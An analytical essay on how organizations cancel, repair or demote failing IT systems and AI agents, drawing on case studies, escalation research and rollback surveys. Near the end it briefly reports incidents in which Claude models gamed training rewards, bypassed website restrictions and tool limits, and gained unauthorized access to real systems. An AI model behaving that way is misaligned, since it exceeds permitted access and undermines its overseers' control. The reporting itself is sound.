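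Lidl, the German supermarket chain, got further. In 2011 it began planning to replace its old stock system with one built on software from the German company SAP. KPS's *World's largest SAP Retail project on the SAP HANA platform*, a press release from the consultancy that helped build the new system, announced that it was running in 100 Austrian stores, out of Lidl's roughly 10,000 stores in 26 countries. MRPeasy's *Lidl cancels SAP ERP implementation after spending 500M Euro and seven years*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the system also went live in Northern Ireland and the United States.

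However, Lidl valued its stock at purchase prices, while SAP's software used retail prices. According to RetailDetail, adapting the software raised costs and made it less efficient. Lidl stopped the project in July 2018, after spending about €500 million, and returned to its old system. It could afford the loss, with annual revenue of close to €100 billion according to *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it*, and most of its stores had never stopped using the old system.

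Birmingham City Council, in England, switched its finance, payroll and personnel work from SAP to Oracle's cloud software in April 2022. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) describes what went wrong. A custom-built tool for matching the council's books to its bank statements did not work, and the council could not produce auditable accounts. About £2 billion of transactions ended up in the wrong place. The log of who had changed what, which the council needed to detect fraud, was switched off for more than 18 months. The external auditor found that nobody had tested four core parts of the system before launch.

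Despite all this, the council kept the system running. It budgeted £5.3 million for support and for staff to correct the accounts by hand, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, and then rebuilt the system on the same Oracle software. The new version went live in August 2026, more than four years after the first. By November the council had spent £128.1 million on the two attempts, 6.4 times the £19.965 million in its 2019 business case. The council effectively went bankrupt in 2023, though the auditor considered the Oracle failure a contributing factor rather than the fundamental one.

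The last step of a reference-class forecast is to compare a specific project, here Birmingham's, with the distribution. On the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, about 22% of projects that cost more than twice their estimates should reach Birmingham's 6.4 times or more. The comparison is rough, since the council paid for two installations. Still, a city planning such a project could have allowed for an overrun of this size.

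### Canceled before launch, repaired after it

The three cases suggest that organizations cancel a system while nobody depends on it but repair it once people depend on it. If so, the usual failure rates are a poor base rate for Gartner's May 2026 forecast, because they mostly count projects that never went live.

| Data | Cases | What counts as failure | Result | Are live systems that were later withdrawn counted? |
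|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standish Group, 1995 report | 8,380 applications | Cancellation during development | 31.1% | No |
| Standish Group, 2010 results | IT projects in many industries | Cancellation before completion, or delivery without any use | 21% | No |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 projects with cost data | None (cost compared with estimate) | Median 1.0, mean 1.8 | No |

These rates are better suited to Gartner's June 2025 forecast that over 40% of agent projects will be canceled. For that to happen, cancellations would have to be about 1.3 times as common as in the 1995 report, or about twice as common as in 2010. This seems quite possible, since Gartner described most agent projects as early experiments.

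Most of the counted failures are cancellations before launch, largely because the surveyors defined failure that way. The data therefore don't show how often firms withdraw systems that are already live.

There is less evidence that firms usually repair live core systems. In the 1995 report, 76% of the projects that reached operation were late, over budget or incomplete, so firms do put flawed systems into use. But Standish Group did not record what happened to those systems later, and a late system does not necessarily do damage. Research on discontinuance gives reasons to expect live systems to survive, such as the routines that form around them, but does not show how often they do.

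Birmingham is a single, famous case. Even if organizations switched off half of all damaged live systems, one picked at random would have a 50% chance of surviving. To be 95% confident that they switch off fewer than 10%, a researcher would need to pick 29 cases at random and find that the owner kept the system in every one. Such a sample would be hard to assemble. *Learning from Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski, 1995) found that most organizations keep no records of their failed projects. The cases that become public may also be unusual, because a council has to answer to auditors and voters for a long repair, while a private company can switch a system off quietly.

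The rule is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A forecaster could reasonably start from either a 10% or a 25% chance that a firm will fully withdraw a damaged core system within two years, and these studies don't show which is better.

Demotion is even harder to estimate, because none of these studies has a category for a system that stays in use with a smaller role. Birmingham's would belong there, because staff took over by hand some of the work the software was supposed to do, and the council decided to withdraw the system from schools. Head teachers had waited months to learn their budgets, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*. Observers also disagree on how to describe the case. The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon* refers to a launch that "had to be rolled back", although the council went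 on using the system for years.

By the definitions used for agents, Birmingham both repaired its system and rolled it back. If other organizations react to a damaging launch the same way, full withdrawal could be rare, while well over 40% of serious failures could lead to some form of demotion. Gartner's forecast includes both withdrawal and demotion.

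## Judging whether a troubled system will be stopped or kept

A base rate describes the average case, but some failing systems are much more likely to survive than others. Researchers have mostly studied this difference through escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Most of these studies examine projects in development rather than systems already in use.

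### How often failing projects continue

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, sent questionnaires to 2,231 US members of a professional association for information systems auditors, and 579 replied. Auditors see many projects and have less reason than project managers to defend any of them. About 70% of the auditors, chosen at random, were asked about a troubled project that had kept receiving resources when they thought managers should have stopped or redirected it. The rest were asked about a completed project that had gone smoothly.

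The researchers estimated how common escalation is from the answers of 361 surveyed auditors with at least three years' experience and at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 38% of their last five projects and 30% of all the projects in their careers had escalated, and they estimated the industry-wide share at 38%. Keil and colleagues concluded that 30% to 40% of projects escalate to some degree. The three answers are close, but they come from the same people and may share a bias. The estimate would be too high if firms send auditors mainly to troubled projects, and too low if firms that employ auditors manage projects unusually well.

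Half of the escalated projects continued for at least 15 months past the point where the auditor would have stopped or redirected them. A firm that delayed that long over an agent would meet a deadline of December 31, 2027 only if the trouble had started by the end of September 2026.

The survey also counts systems that organizations withdrew after putting them into use, which the usual cancellation rates do not. Organizations withdrew 20 of the 243 escalated projects, or 8%. Another 55 were completed and successful, and 44 were "less than successful". If these three groups are the ones that went live, organizations later withdrew 17% of them. Adding the 56 partially completed projects lowers the figure to 11%. Both figures fall between 10% and 25%, which seemed reasonable starting points for a damaged core system. This is only a rough check. The figures may be too high for a two-year forecast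 because the survey set no time limit. They may also be too low, because many of the projects may have been merely late or expensive, and firms probably withdraw those less often than systems that do damage.

### Four explanations

Keil and colleagues tested four theories of why managers carry on. According to one, self-justification theory, managers want to prove to themselves and others that their original decision was sound. In a role-playing experiment by the management researcher Barry Staw, participants divided money between two divisions of an imaginary company. They favored an earlier choice most when they had made it themselves. Some later experiments under similar conditions did not find this effect.

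Prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people take more risks when all their options look like losses. Suppose a manager has spent $10 million on a failing project. Stopping looks like a certain loss of $10 million, while spending another $2 million offers some chance of recovering everything. The gamble is tempting, even though the $10 million has been spent either way. This influence of past spending on decisions is called the sunk cost effect. It does not depend on personal responsibility, so a manager who inherited the project can feel it too.

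Agency theory, which is unrelated to AI agents, deals with people who delegate work to others. A project manager usually knows more about a project than the executives above, and may expect to be punished for reporting failure. Continuing the project then helps the manager's career but harms the firm. In a laboratory experiment by Harrison and Harrell, participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project if they believed that only they knew its prospects and that stopping would damage their reputation.

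Approach-avoidance theory describes a conflict between forces that encourage people to persist and those that encourage them to quit. One force for persisting is the completion effect, in which motivation grows as people get closer to a goal. In software projects, people can easily misjudge how close they are. Programmers' estimates of finished work tend to rise steadily to about 90% and then stall, and some projects have been "90% complete" for half their duration.

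The auditors reported whether the main decision maker had shown behavior typical of each theory, such as the attitude that "we have come too far to quit now". For each theory, the researchers built a statistical model from these answers and the project's size. The table gives an odds ratio for each factor, which is how much the factor's presence multiplies the odds of escalation. With an odds ratio of 21.3, a project that had a 20% chance of escalating (odds of 1 to 4) without the completion effect would have an 84% chance with it.

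| Theory | Factor and odds ratio | Escalated projects the model classified correctly | Smooth projects it classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Justifying oneself to others, 3.6; justifying oneself inwardly, 1.2 (not significant) | 84% | 40% |
| Prospect theory | Sunk cost, 4.2 | 85% | 37% |
| Agency theory | Superiors lack information, 7.3; manager's interests conflict with the firm's, 3.7 | 78% | 72% |
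| Approach-avoidance | Completion effect, 21.3 | 77% | 71% |

The first two models look good at detecting escalation only because they classified most projects as escalated, including most of those that weren't. The model based on the completion effect separated the two groups best. It correctly classified more than 70% of each group, both in the data used to build it and in 80 projects the researchers had held back.

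The odds ratio of 21.3 probably overstates the completion effect's influence on managers. When a project is going smoothly, nobody proposes stopping it, so nobody has to argue that it has come too far to quit. The argument may therefore be a sign that a project is in trouble without explaining why managers continued it. A better test would compare troubled projects that managers continued with those they stopped promptly. The auditors also had difficulty separating closeness to completion from sunk cost. Answers to one of the two sunk-cost questions matched the completion effect so closely that the researchers dropped it.

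The weak result for inward self-justification also proves little, because an auditor cannot observe a manager's thoughts. The researchers had to rely on outward behavior, such as repeatedly expressing support for the project, which managers of healthy projects do too.

### Bad news that stops on the way up

A decision maker can escalate a project without knowing that it is failing. Keil and colleagues count a project as escalating if someone in the organization has bad news about it and the project continues because nobody deals with that news properly. They take two ways this can happen from Keil and Robey's *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (1999). In the mum effect, people who know about a problem keep it from their superiors. In the deaf effect, the superiors hear about the problem but ignore or discount it. The auditors said the main decision maker had concealed negative information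 from top management in 39% of the projects they described, and had put a positive spin on it in 54%.

The London Stock Exchange had trouble of both kinds with Taurus, a computer system meant to replace paper in the settlement of share trades. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* recounts that Peter Rawlins, who became chief executive in November 1989, had doubts about Taurus from the start. Whenever he asked about it, people told him it was in good hands and he should leave it alone. He left it alone for about three years, through repeated delays. In December 1992 consultants told him that the design was still incomplete and the system needed another three years. He persuaded the board to cancel it in March 1993. By then the exchange had spent over £80 million on it, and securities firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

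Both effects keep governance shortfalls from leading to rollbacks, but at different stages. Better logs and monitoring can help with the mum effect, because executives no longer depend on what subordinates choose to tell them. These tools help much less with the deaf effect, because the executives already have the information.

Managers can de-escalate without ending a project. Keil and colleagues include redirection, such as redefining the project or splitting off a smaller part to concentrate on, because it reduces commitment to the original plan. By this reasoning, demoting an AI agent and decommissioning it are both de-escalation. Demotion is probably easier for managers to accept, since they can present it as an adjustment without admitting that the agent was a mistake. The survey's questions covered stopping and redirecting together, so its results cannot confirm this.

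### What keeps a live system in use

A live system has already been completed, so the strongest factor in the auditors' survey doesn't apply to it directly. It may apply once a firm starts repairing the system and each fix looks like the last one needed. A live system also has users and connections to other software, which give managers new reasons to keep it.

Inconsistent vocabulary complicates research on these reasons. *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* reviewed 55 studies from 1991 to 2017 and found no consensus on what discontinuance means. Recker (2016), in *Reasoning about Discontinuance of Information System Use*, distinguishes it from replacement. In Recker's sense, a firm that discontinues a system keeps doing the same task without switching to another system. Recker studied individual users and argued that someone who finds a system nearly useless may still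 prefer it to having no system. Firms probably reason the same way.

Recker also summarizes 2011 research by Furneaux and Wade on how organizations make this decision. In their account, managers are more willing to replace a system if it lacks capabilities they need or if support for it is hard to get. They are less willing if the system is integrated with others, because the firm would have to rebuild those links. Past investment had no significant effect on managers' intentions, although theory and the researchers' own interviews had given reason to expect one.

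A later survey of 112 senior information systems managers, *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017), may explain why. Those who saw greater risks in replacing a system were less inclined to do it, and managers saw greater risks where the system was complex or the firm had invested heavily in it. Heavy investment may therefore discourage replacement more because it signals how much could go wrong during a change than because managers hate to waste money. However, both surveys measured intentions, and a manager who intends to replace a system may not get the budget. They also covered only replacement, so they provide little evidence of how often firms switch a system off without replacing it.

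Mehrizi and colleagues studied how four software companies wound down old products after deciding to do so. The companies went through up to four phases. In "realization", staff examined the old system critically but still relied on it. In "reversion", they went back to developing it for customers who still used it. In "handover", they built links to carry data to the new system, and in "marginalization", they gradually cut back the old system's use and support. The phases overlapped, and companies often returned to an earlier one.

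The smallest company, with about 10 clients and a single product, largely skipped reversion and handover and finished in three years. A company with about 100 clients took eight years. The two largest each had at least 900 clients and sold many interdependent products. One gave its clients a strict deadline and took 11 years, while the other kept supporting the old system for clients who were slow to leave and took more than 13. With only four companies, the researchers cannot separate the effect of client numbers from that of interdependence. None of the four was reacting to an incident.

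Reversion makes a withdrawal hard for outsiders to recognize. When one of these companies added features to an old product it had already decided to drop, an observer would have taken this for renewed commitment.

### Denver's baggage system

Managers at Denver International Airport reduced their commitment to its automated baggage system before launch, yet an airline kept using part of it long afterwards. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995), a fact sheet from the US Congress's audit office, says the city first planned to move bags with ordinary tugs and carts. It later chose an automated system, despite the risk that it would not be ready for the airport's planned opening in October 1993. Westword's *Crash and Carry*, a Denver newspaper article from before the airport opened, reported that the city's own consultants had advised against such a system four years earlier and that their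 report had been buried. The automated system also had no backup.

In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. They saw clothes and other belongings lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely but at first stood by the system. He said the airport would not open until he had seen it work.

The cost of the delay was easy to see. By August, when Webb announced that the city would build a conventional system after all, it was paying $33 million a month in interest, maintenance and operating costs for an airport without passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover*. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) put the deficit at $18 million to $19 million a month after counting income from the old airport. The conventional system would cost about $51 million, less than three months of that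 deficit.

*De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, a case study of the airport, divides the city's retreat from its original baggage system into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the plan, looking for an alternative and carrying out an exit. MIT Sloan Management Review describes what moved the city from one phase to the next. Press coverage and the failed test made the problem undeniable. The daily cost of delay then led the city to ask how to open the airport rather than how to make the baggage system work. An outside consultant's report made tugs and carts a respectable choice and made it easier to blame the contractor. City officials called this conventional system a "backup", so they never had to announce that they had abandoned the original plan.

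United Airlines, the airport's largest tenant, had put a lot of work into automation and tried to block the change. Under a compromise, the contractor built a simplified automated system for United's concourse, while the other two concourses used carts. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late.

United then used the simplified system for its outgoing flights for ten years. It broke down regularly, as The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) reported, and never worked for incoming bags. United abandoned it in 2005 while trying to emerge from bankruptcy, because handling bags manually would save about $1 million a month in maintenance. Its lease required it to pay the city $60 million a year until 2025 whether or not it used the system, and United sensibly based its decision on the money it could still save.

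Denver's airport baggage system fits the pattern suggested by Confirm, Lidl and Birmingham. The city abandoned automation on two concourses before the airport opened, but a poor system stayed in use on the third for a decade.

### When carrying on is right

Some of this persistence may be good judgment. In the auditors' survey, 23% of the escalated projects were completed successfully, even though an auditor believed managers should have stopped or redirected them. Suppose finishing a project would cost another $2 million and success would bring in $10 million. With a 23% chance of success, continuing would return $2.3 million on average, slightly more than it costs, even though the project would fail about three times in four. The calculation ignores money already spent, and redirecting the project might return even more.

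Being close to completion can also be a good reason to continue. If a project really is 90% finished, the remaining cost is small compared with the benefit of having the system. This reasoning fails when the estimate of progress is wrong, as it often is in software.

Managers may also have goals other than a financial return. *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023) describes a review in which Nicholas Berente and colleagues examined hundreds of papers and found four standards that people use to justify long projects: cost, innovation, confidence in their engineers, and organizational rules and decision rights. Denver's officials wanted a next-generation airport and were willing to pay for it. That goal helps explain why they persisted, but it does less to excuse them, because almost any overspending can be justified by some goal.

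A firm that stops at the first sign of trouble will also cancel projects that would have succeeded. Keil and colleagues point out that a firm can cancel fewer good projects only by continuing more bad ones, and vice versa, and they leave each firm to decide which error is worse. A low rate of rollbacks therefore does not prove that managers are irrational. How often firms keep troubled agents matters more to a forecaster than why they do, since an agent that a firm keeps for good reasons counts against Gartner's forecast as much as one it keeps out of pride.

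### Signs to look for

The following signs can move an estimate above or below the base rate. The evidence ratings apply to live systems, so results from projects still in development count for less.

| Sign | Which way it points | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of integration | Many links to other systems favor keeping it | Moderate. A survey of managers' intentions and the four software companies agree |
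| Sunk cost | Heavy past spending favors keeping it | Mixed. The effect appears in experiments and in the auditors' survey, but for live systems it seems to work mainly through the perceived risk of replacement |
| A visible champion | A senior person whose reputation depends on the system favors keeping it, and that person's departure favors stopping | Fairly weak. Concern for how one looks to others had an odds ratio of 3.6, but only for projects in development |
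| Who bears the losses | Stopping is likelier if the people who decide also pay for continuing | Weak. It fits agency theory and the Denver case, but none of the surveys measured it directly |
| A fallback | A working alternative favors stopping | Fairly weak. It rests on a few cases, with indirect support from the finding that perceived risk discourages replacement |
| Capability and support | Missing features or poor support favor replacement | Moderate, but based on intentions |

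A troubled system can survive for years after its champion leaves. Berente and colleagues found that outside criticism or new management often leads organizations to reduce their commitment, but Rawlins, a newcomer with no stake in Taurus, let it run for three years. When he acted, he offered to take the blame so that the board could save face, and he resigned the day the board met to cancel Taurus.

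A forecaster has to consider who bears the losses as well as the total cost. Denver ran a deficit every month the airport stayed closed, and it acted within months of the failed test. The cost of the baggage system rose from $195 million to more than $290 million, but GAO expected the airport to pass most of this on to the airlines. The overrun therefore put less pressure on the officials in charge than the delay did.

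The signs also overlap, so adding up a score would count some facts twice. A deeply integrated system has usually cost a lot and is hard to do without, so three of the signs may reflect a single fact. Nobody has tested the whole list on systems whose outcome was still unknown.

A fallback is the easiest sign to check, and organizations had one in several of the best-known withdrawals. Denver had tugs and carts, Lidl had its old stock system, and the London Stock Exchange still had the system that Taurus was supposed to improve on. But all of these organizations stopped, so their cases cannot show how often organizations with a fallback carry on anyway. United had a fallback throughout its ten years with the automated system, because its staff were already moving incoming bags by hand. This made it possible to stop, but the airline did so only when it badly needed the money.

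## Checking the prediction against AI systems already withdrawn or restricted

Over the past decade, governments have withdrawn many automated decision systems. These programs make decisions about people or help officials do so, for example by scoring a family's risk of child abuse or flagging a benefit claim as possible fraud. They resemble AI agents more closely than a stock system or a baggage line does, because organizations delegate part of their judgment to them.

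### Systems that governments stopped using

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 such systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or canceled. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab looked for cases from February to September 2020 by asking academics and campaigners for examples and searching news reports and official documents. Agencies had dropped 3 systems during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use.

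Excluding bans, 31 of 43 cancellations (72%) came after launch. The list probably misses many earlier cancellations, because the public seldom hears about a government system until it is live. The 72% figure therefore may not contradict the pattern in enterprise systems, where organizations cancel before launch and repair afterward. The list also doesn't count the systems that agencies kept, so it can't be used to calculate what share were cancelled.

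The study is more useful on causes. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, an average of 2.4 per case.

| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticized it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials were concerned about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
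| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew it | 3 |

Poor results and outside pressure mattered more than reviews of controls. Even the 12 critical reviews came largely from watchdogs such as inspectors general and privacy commissioners, not from agencies' own control staff, and almost all coincided with critical press coverage.

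The method favors causes that become public. Researchers who search the press and ask campaigners for cases will find many in which the press and campaigners played a part, but they will rarely find an agency that quietly dropped a system after an internal audit. This bias can't explain why doubts about effectiveness are the most common cause, though, since an agency can develop those on its own.

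Outside pressure often took a long time to work. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, wrongly identified thousands of people as having been overpaid and left them to prove otherwise. The government kept it for nearly four years, through official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of PRECOBS, a crime prediction program, during a trial, and the results helped persuade the state not to adopt the program.

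### From discovery to "death"

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics had wanted stopped, in fields from hiring to policing. Organizations had abandoned 24 of them (60%), and 16 were still in use. The researchers defined abandonment as any decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its harms, including cases in which the owner later replaced it. The 60% figure does not show how often critics succeed in general, because they chose cases with plenty of public documentation and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

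The researchers divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Tessa, a chatbot run by an American charity for people with eating disorders, went through most of them quickly. Shortly after the charity fired its hotline staff, a user discovered that Tessa gave harmful advice and described it on Instagram. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence, usually by testing the system or requesting documents about its design. Criticism of Tessa then spread widely online. In the dialogue phase, the charity's communications chief accused the user of lying but withdrew the accusation after a public outcry. The charity then decided to drop Tessa. The last phase, death, covers what the owner does afterward about people the system has already harmed, and in most of the cases the owner did nothing for them.

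The phases can overlap, repeat or not occur, and many owners tried repairs before abandoning the system. In most of the 24 cases, the owner made the final decision, not a court or legislature. Oregon's human services department, for example, halted a four-year-old pilot of a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for people whose care benefits Idaho had cut spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement.

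Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts had more influence than the record shows. Counts of rollbacks that firms attribute to weak governance have the same problem, because a firm may prefer to say it acted for safety rather than because the agent was unprofitable.

The study found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes depended on. When courts struck down programs that assessed people for care benefits, officials had to rush to find another way to assess them. Consumer products were also abandoned faster than systems used on people who did not know about them. A customer-service agent is both visible and fairly self-contained, so firms will probably withdraw it more readily than an agent built into a payroll system. The most detailed survey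 of agent rollbacks covers only agents that communicate with customers, so it may overstate how readily firms withdraw agents in general.

A withdrawn product can also survive elsewhere. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Dozens of other US cities had contracts for the software, many previously undisclosed, and another company bought some of the technology in 2023.

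### Sinch's 74%

That survey comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses. On May 13, 2026, 13 days before Gartner issued its forecast, Sinch (2026) announced that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live AI agent for customer communications because of a governance failure. The figure was 81% among organizations with "fully mature guardrails".

According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited the 2,527 respondents in January 2026. They came from ten countries and six industries, worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, and were directly responsible for AI in customer communications.

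Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) applies the 74% rollback figure only to organizations that had successfully deployed an agent, a qualification missing from the press release's headline. If these are the 62% of surveyed organizations that had a live agent, about 46% of all those surveyed had rolled one back. The share of enterprises in general would be lower still, because the survey excluded those with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

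Still, 46% is above Gartner's 40%, and these firms had reached that level four months before Gartner's forecast. Either the forecast had already come true for large firms when Gartner made it, or the two companies were counting different things. The second explanation is more likely, for three reasons.

Gartner's forecast is about autonomous agents, while Sinch asked about any AI agent that communicates with customers. Some of these may only answer questions, and a company has little authority to take away from an agent that can't issue a refund or change an account.

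The wording of the question also made it easy to say yes. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026). One agent on one occasion was enough, and TechRadar reported the result as "at least one" agent per firm. The average organization used agents on 3.3 channels, such as email, web chat and voice. If each channel had one agent and rollbacks were independent, a firm-level rate of 74% would require only about a third of the agents to have been withdrawn.

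"Rolled back" is ambiguous too. To a software engineer, it usually means returning to an earlier version. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic rolled back three days of training on one of its Claude models after the model began to game its rewards, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The rollback discarded what the model had learned in those days but took no authority away from an agent in use. A firm that replaces a faulty version of a chatbot with the previous one could also truthfully answer yes to Sinch's question without demoting anything.

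### Governance or poor quality?

Sinch's question also asked for the main governance reason for any rollback. Of all organizations that had deployed agents, 31% cited a leak of personal or customer data, 22% cited made-up content or risk to the brand, and 16% cited a lack of auditability (they could not establish what had gone wrong). Sinch and much of the press coverage describe the last figure as 16% of rollbacks, but the published answers add up to 100% only if they include organizations with no rollback. Among organizations that did roll back an agent, the shares are about 42%, 30% and 22%. One version of the results on Sinch's website gives decimals, but these mean little because another version there differs by a point or two.

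Classifying made-up content as a governance failure is debatable, because a chatbot that invents a returns policy could equally be considered a poor product. Excluding made-up content would lower the share of deployers reporting a governance rollback from 74% to about 52%.

The question did not let respondents report a rollback for any other reason, such as cost, low use or lack of benefit. Sinch's findings therefore can't show that weak governance causes more rollbacks than poor results do. Other research focuses more on value. Gartner's June 2025 forecast of canceled projects listed rising costs and unclear business value ahead of weak risk controls, and a Boston Consulting Group survey that Sinch cites found that 60% of companies had yet to get material value from AI.

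Analysts who spoke to Customer Experience Dive about Sinch's results also talked mainly about quality. Chuck Gahun of the research firm Forrester mentioned bad data, a lack of logs, and wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers. Greg Carlucci of Gartner said that most brands don't have unified, clean data, and that some faults will appear only once customers use the agent. Poor quality and weak governance are hard to separate in such accounts, because better testing or monitoring might have caught the bad answers. The government cases have the same overlap, since agencies most often doubted that a system worked, but many had put it into use without finding out whether it did.

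The cover of a North American edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* offers another explanation, that the problem is not readers' AI but their communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells. Sinch's main evidence is that satisfaction with this infrastructure was the best predictor of "AI deployment success", with a correlation of 0.52. But the correlation is with respondents' confidence, which the same survey found had almost nothing to do with rollbacks. Of the respondents who felt somewhat or very confident, 75% had been through a rollback. The infrastructure finding is therefore little help in explaining what causes rollbacks.

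Sinch's commercial interest is less of a problem for the 74% figure itself, because Sinch did not recruit the respondents. The sample is also large enough that chance would move the figure by only two or three percentage points. The wording of the question is a much bigger source of error.

### Why well-governed firms reported more rollbacks

Organizations with fully mature guardrails reported more rollbacks than average (81% against 74%), though they should have fewer if good controls prevent failures. Sinch's explanation is that organizations with better monitoring see failures that others miss. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that a firm needs logs and a named owner before it can trace a failure to its controls. Sinch's industry figures fit the explanation less well. Technology companies, which might be expected to monitor software well, had the lowest rollback rate of any industry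 (66%), and professional services firms had the highest (85%).

The number of agents may explain the difference just as well. Among financial firms, each step up in guardrail maturity roughly doubled the odds of being at the most advanced stage of deployment. More agents on more channels give a firm more chances of a rollback. Under the same rough assumptions that gave a rollback rate of one-third per channel, a firm with 3.3 channels has a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and a firm with 4.1 channels has an 81% chance. The extra 0.8 channels would account for the whole gap, even if mature firms were no better at noticing failures.

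Withdrawing an agent could also lead to better governance, since it gives a firm a strong reason to improve its controls. By the time the firm is surveyed, it may have both a past withdrawal and mature controls, and a single survey can't show which came first.

Mature firms may also act sooner on the same failure. A firm that requires its agent to be stopped after any leak of customer data will roll it back after every leak it finds, while another firm may apologize to the customer and keep the agent running. In that case, a high rollback rate is a sign that the controls work. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, said in a prepared statement quoted by Customer Experience Dive that higher rates reflect better monitoring and control, though elsewhere he has used the same 81% to argue that governance isn't the fix.

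Finally, the reported maturity of guardrails depends on who is asked. Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) reports that 36% of top executives in healthcare called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them. Similarly, 78% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders. This nine-point gap is larger than the one Sinch attributes to monitoring. Business leaders may not hear about every rollback, or technical leaders may count version changes as rollbacks.

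These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, a survey would need to record how many agents each firm runs, how long it has run them, and when it introduced each control. Until then, the 81% is weak evidence either that governance fails or that it succeeds by exposing problems.

### A sudden preference for human approval

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that firms became more cautious about unreviewed software changes in the summer of 2026. Plumb reports that among respondents at organizations with autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

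Only about 118 of the August respondents worked at organizations with such agents. If those respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 42% would be about nine points, but they chose to take part, and the July respondents were a separate group. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). This doesn't explain the difference between July and August, because the share of these buyers who allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them also fell, from 88% to 61%.

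Other differences between the groups may explain more of the increase in caution. Reported use of OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a product that fast, so the August respondents probably came from rather different organizations. Caution may have increased, but probably by less than the reported doubling.

A preference for human approval also doesn't amount to a demotion. In August, 32% of the respondents with autonomous agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24% were building toward it. A firm that drops plans to allow such changes leaves its agents' permissions as they were. Only a firm that had let an agent act alone and then withdrew that permission would count toward Gartner's forecast, and the published results don't show how many did. The survey is better evidence that firms are delaying greater autonomy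 than that they are demoting agents.

### What happened after four withdrawals

None of these surveys tracked whether withdrawn agents were later put back into use. Individual cases can show this, although well-known ones are not typical.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

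Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension was to last until Anthropic had confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. By early December, there was no public sign that Anthropic had restored access.

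This was a pause that reduced what Claude could reach but did not end the evaluations. Anthropic's earlier pauses suggest that access will return. Anthropic briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity evaluations and paused external ones of unreleased models after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in tests it reported in July. By the end of August, both were running again, and Anthropic had moved risky internal tests into stronger isolation, added a program that blocks escape attempts, and asked outside testers to follow new rules. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. However, these were an AI developer's tests, and no customers depended on them during the pause. A firm with customers waiting would be under more pressure to switch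 an agent back on before the fix was ready.

Like companies that use AI agents in office software, robotaxi owners give an AI system authority to act and sometimes take part of it back. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

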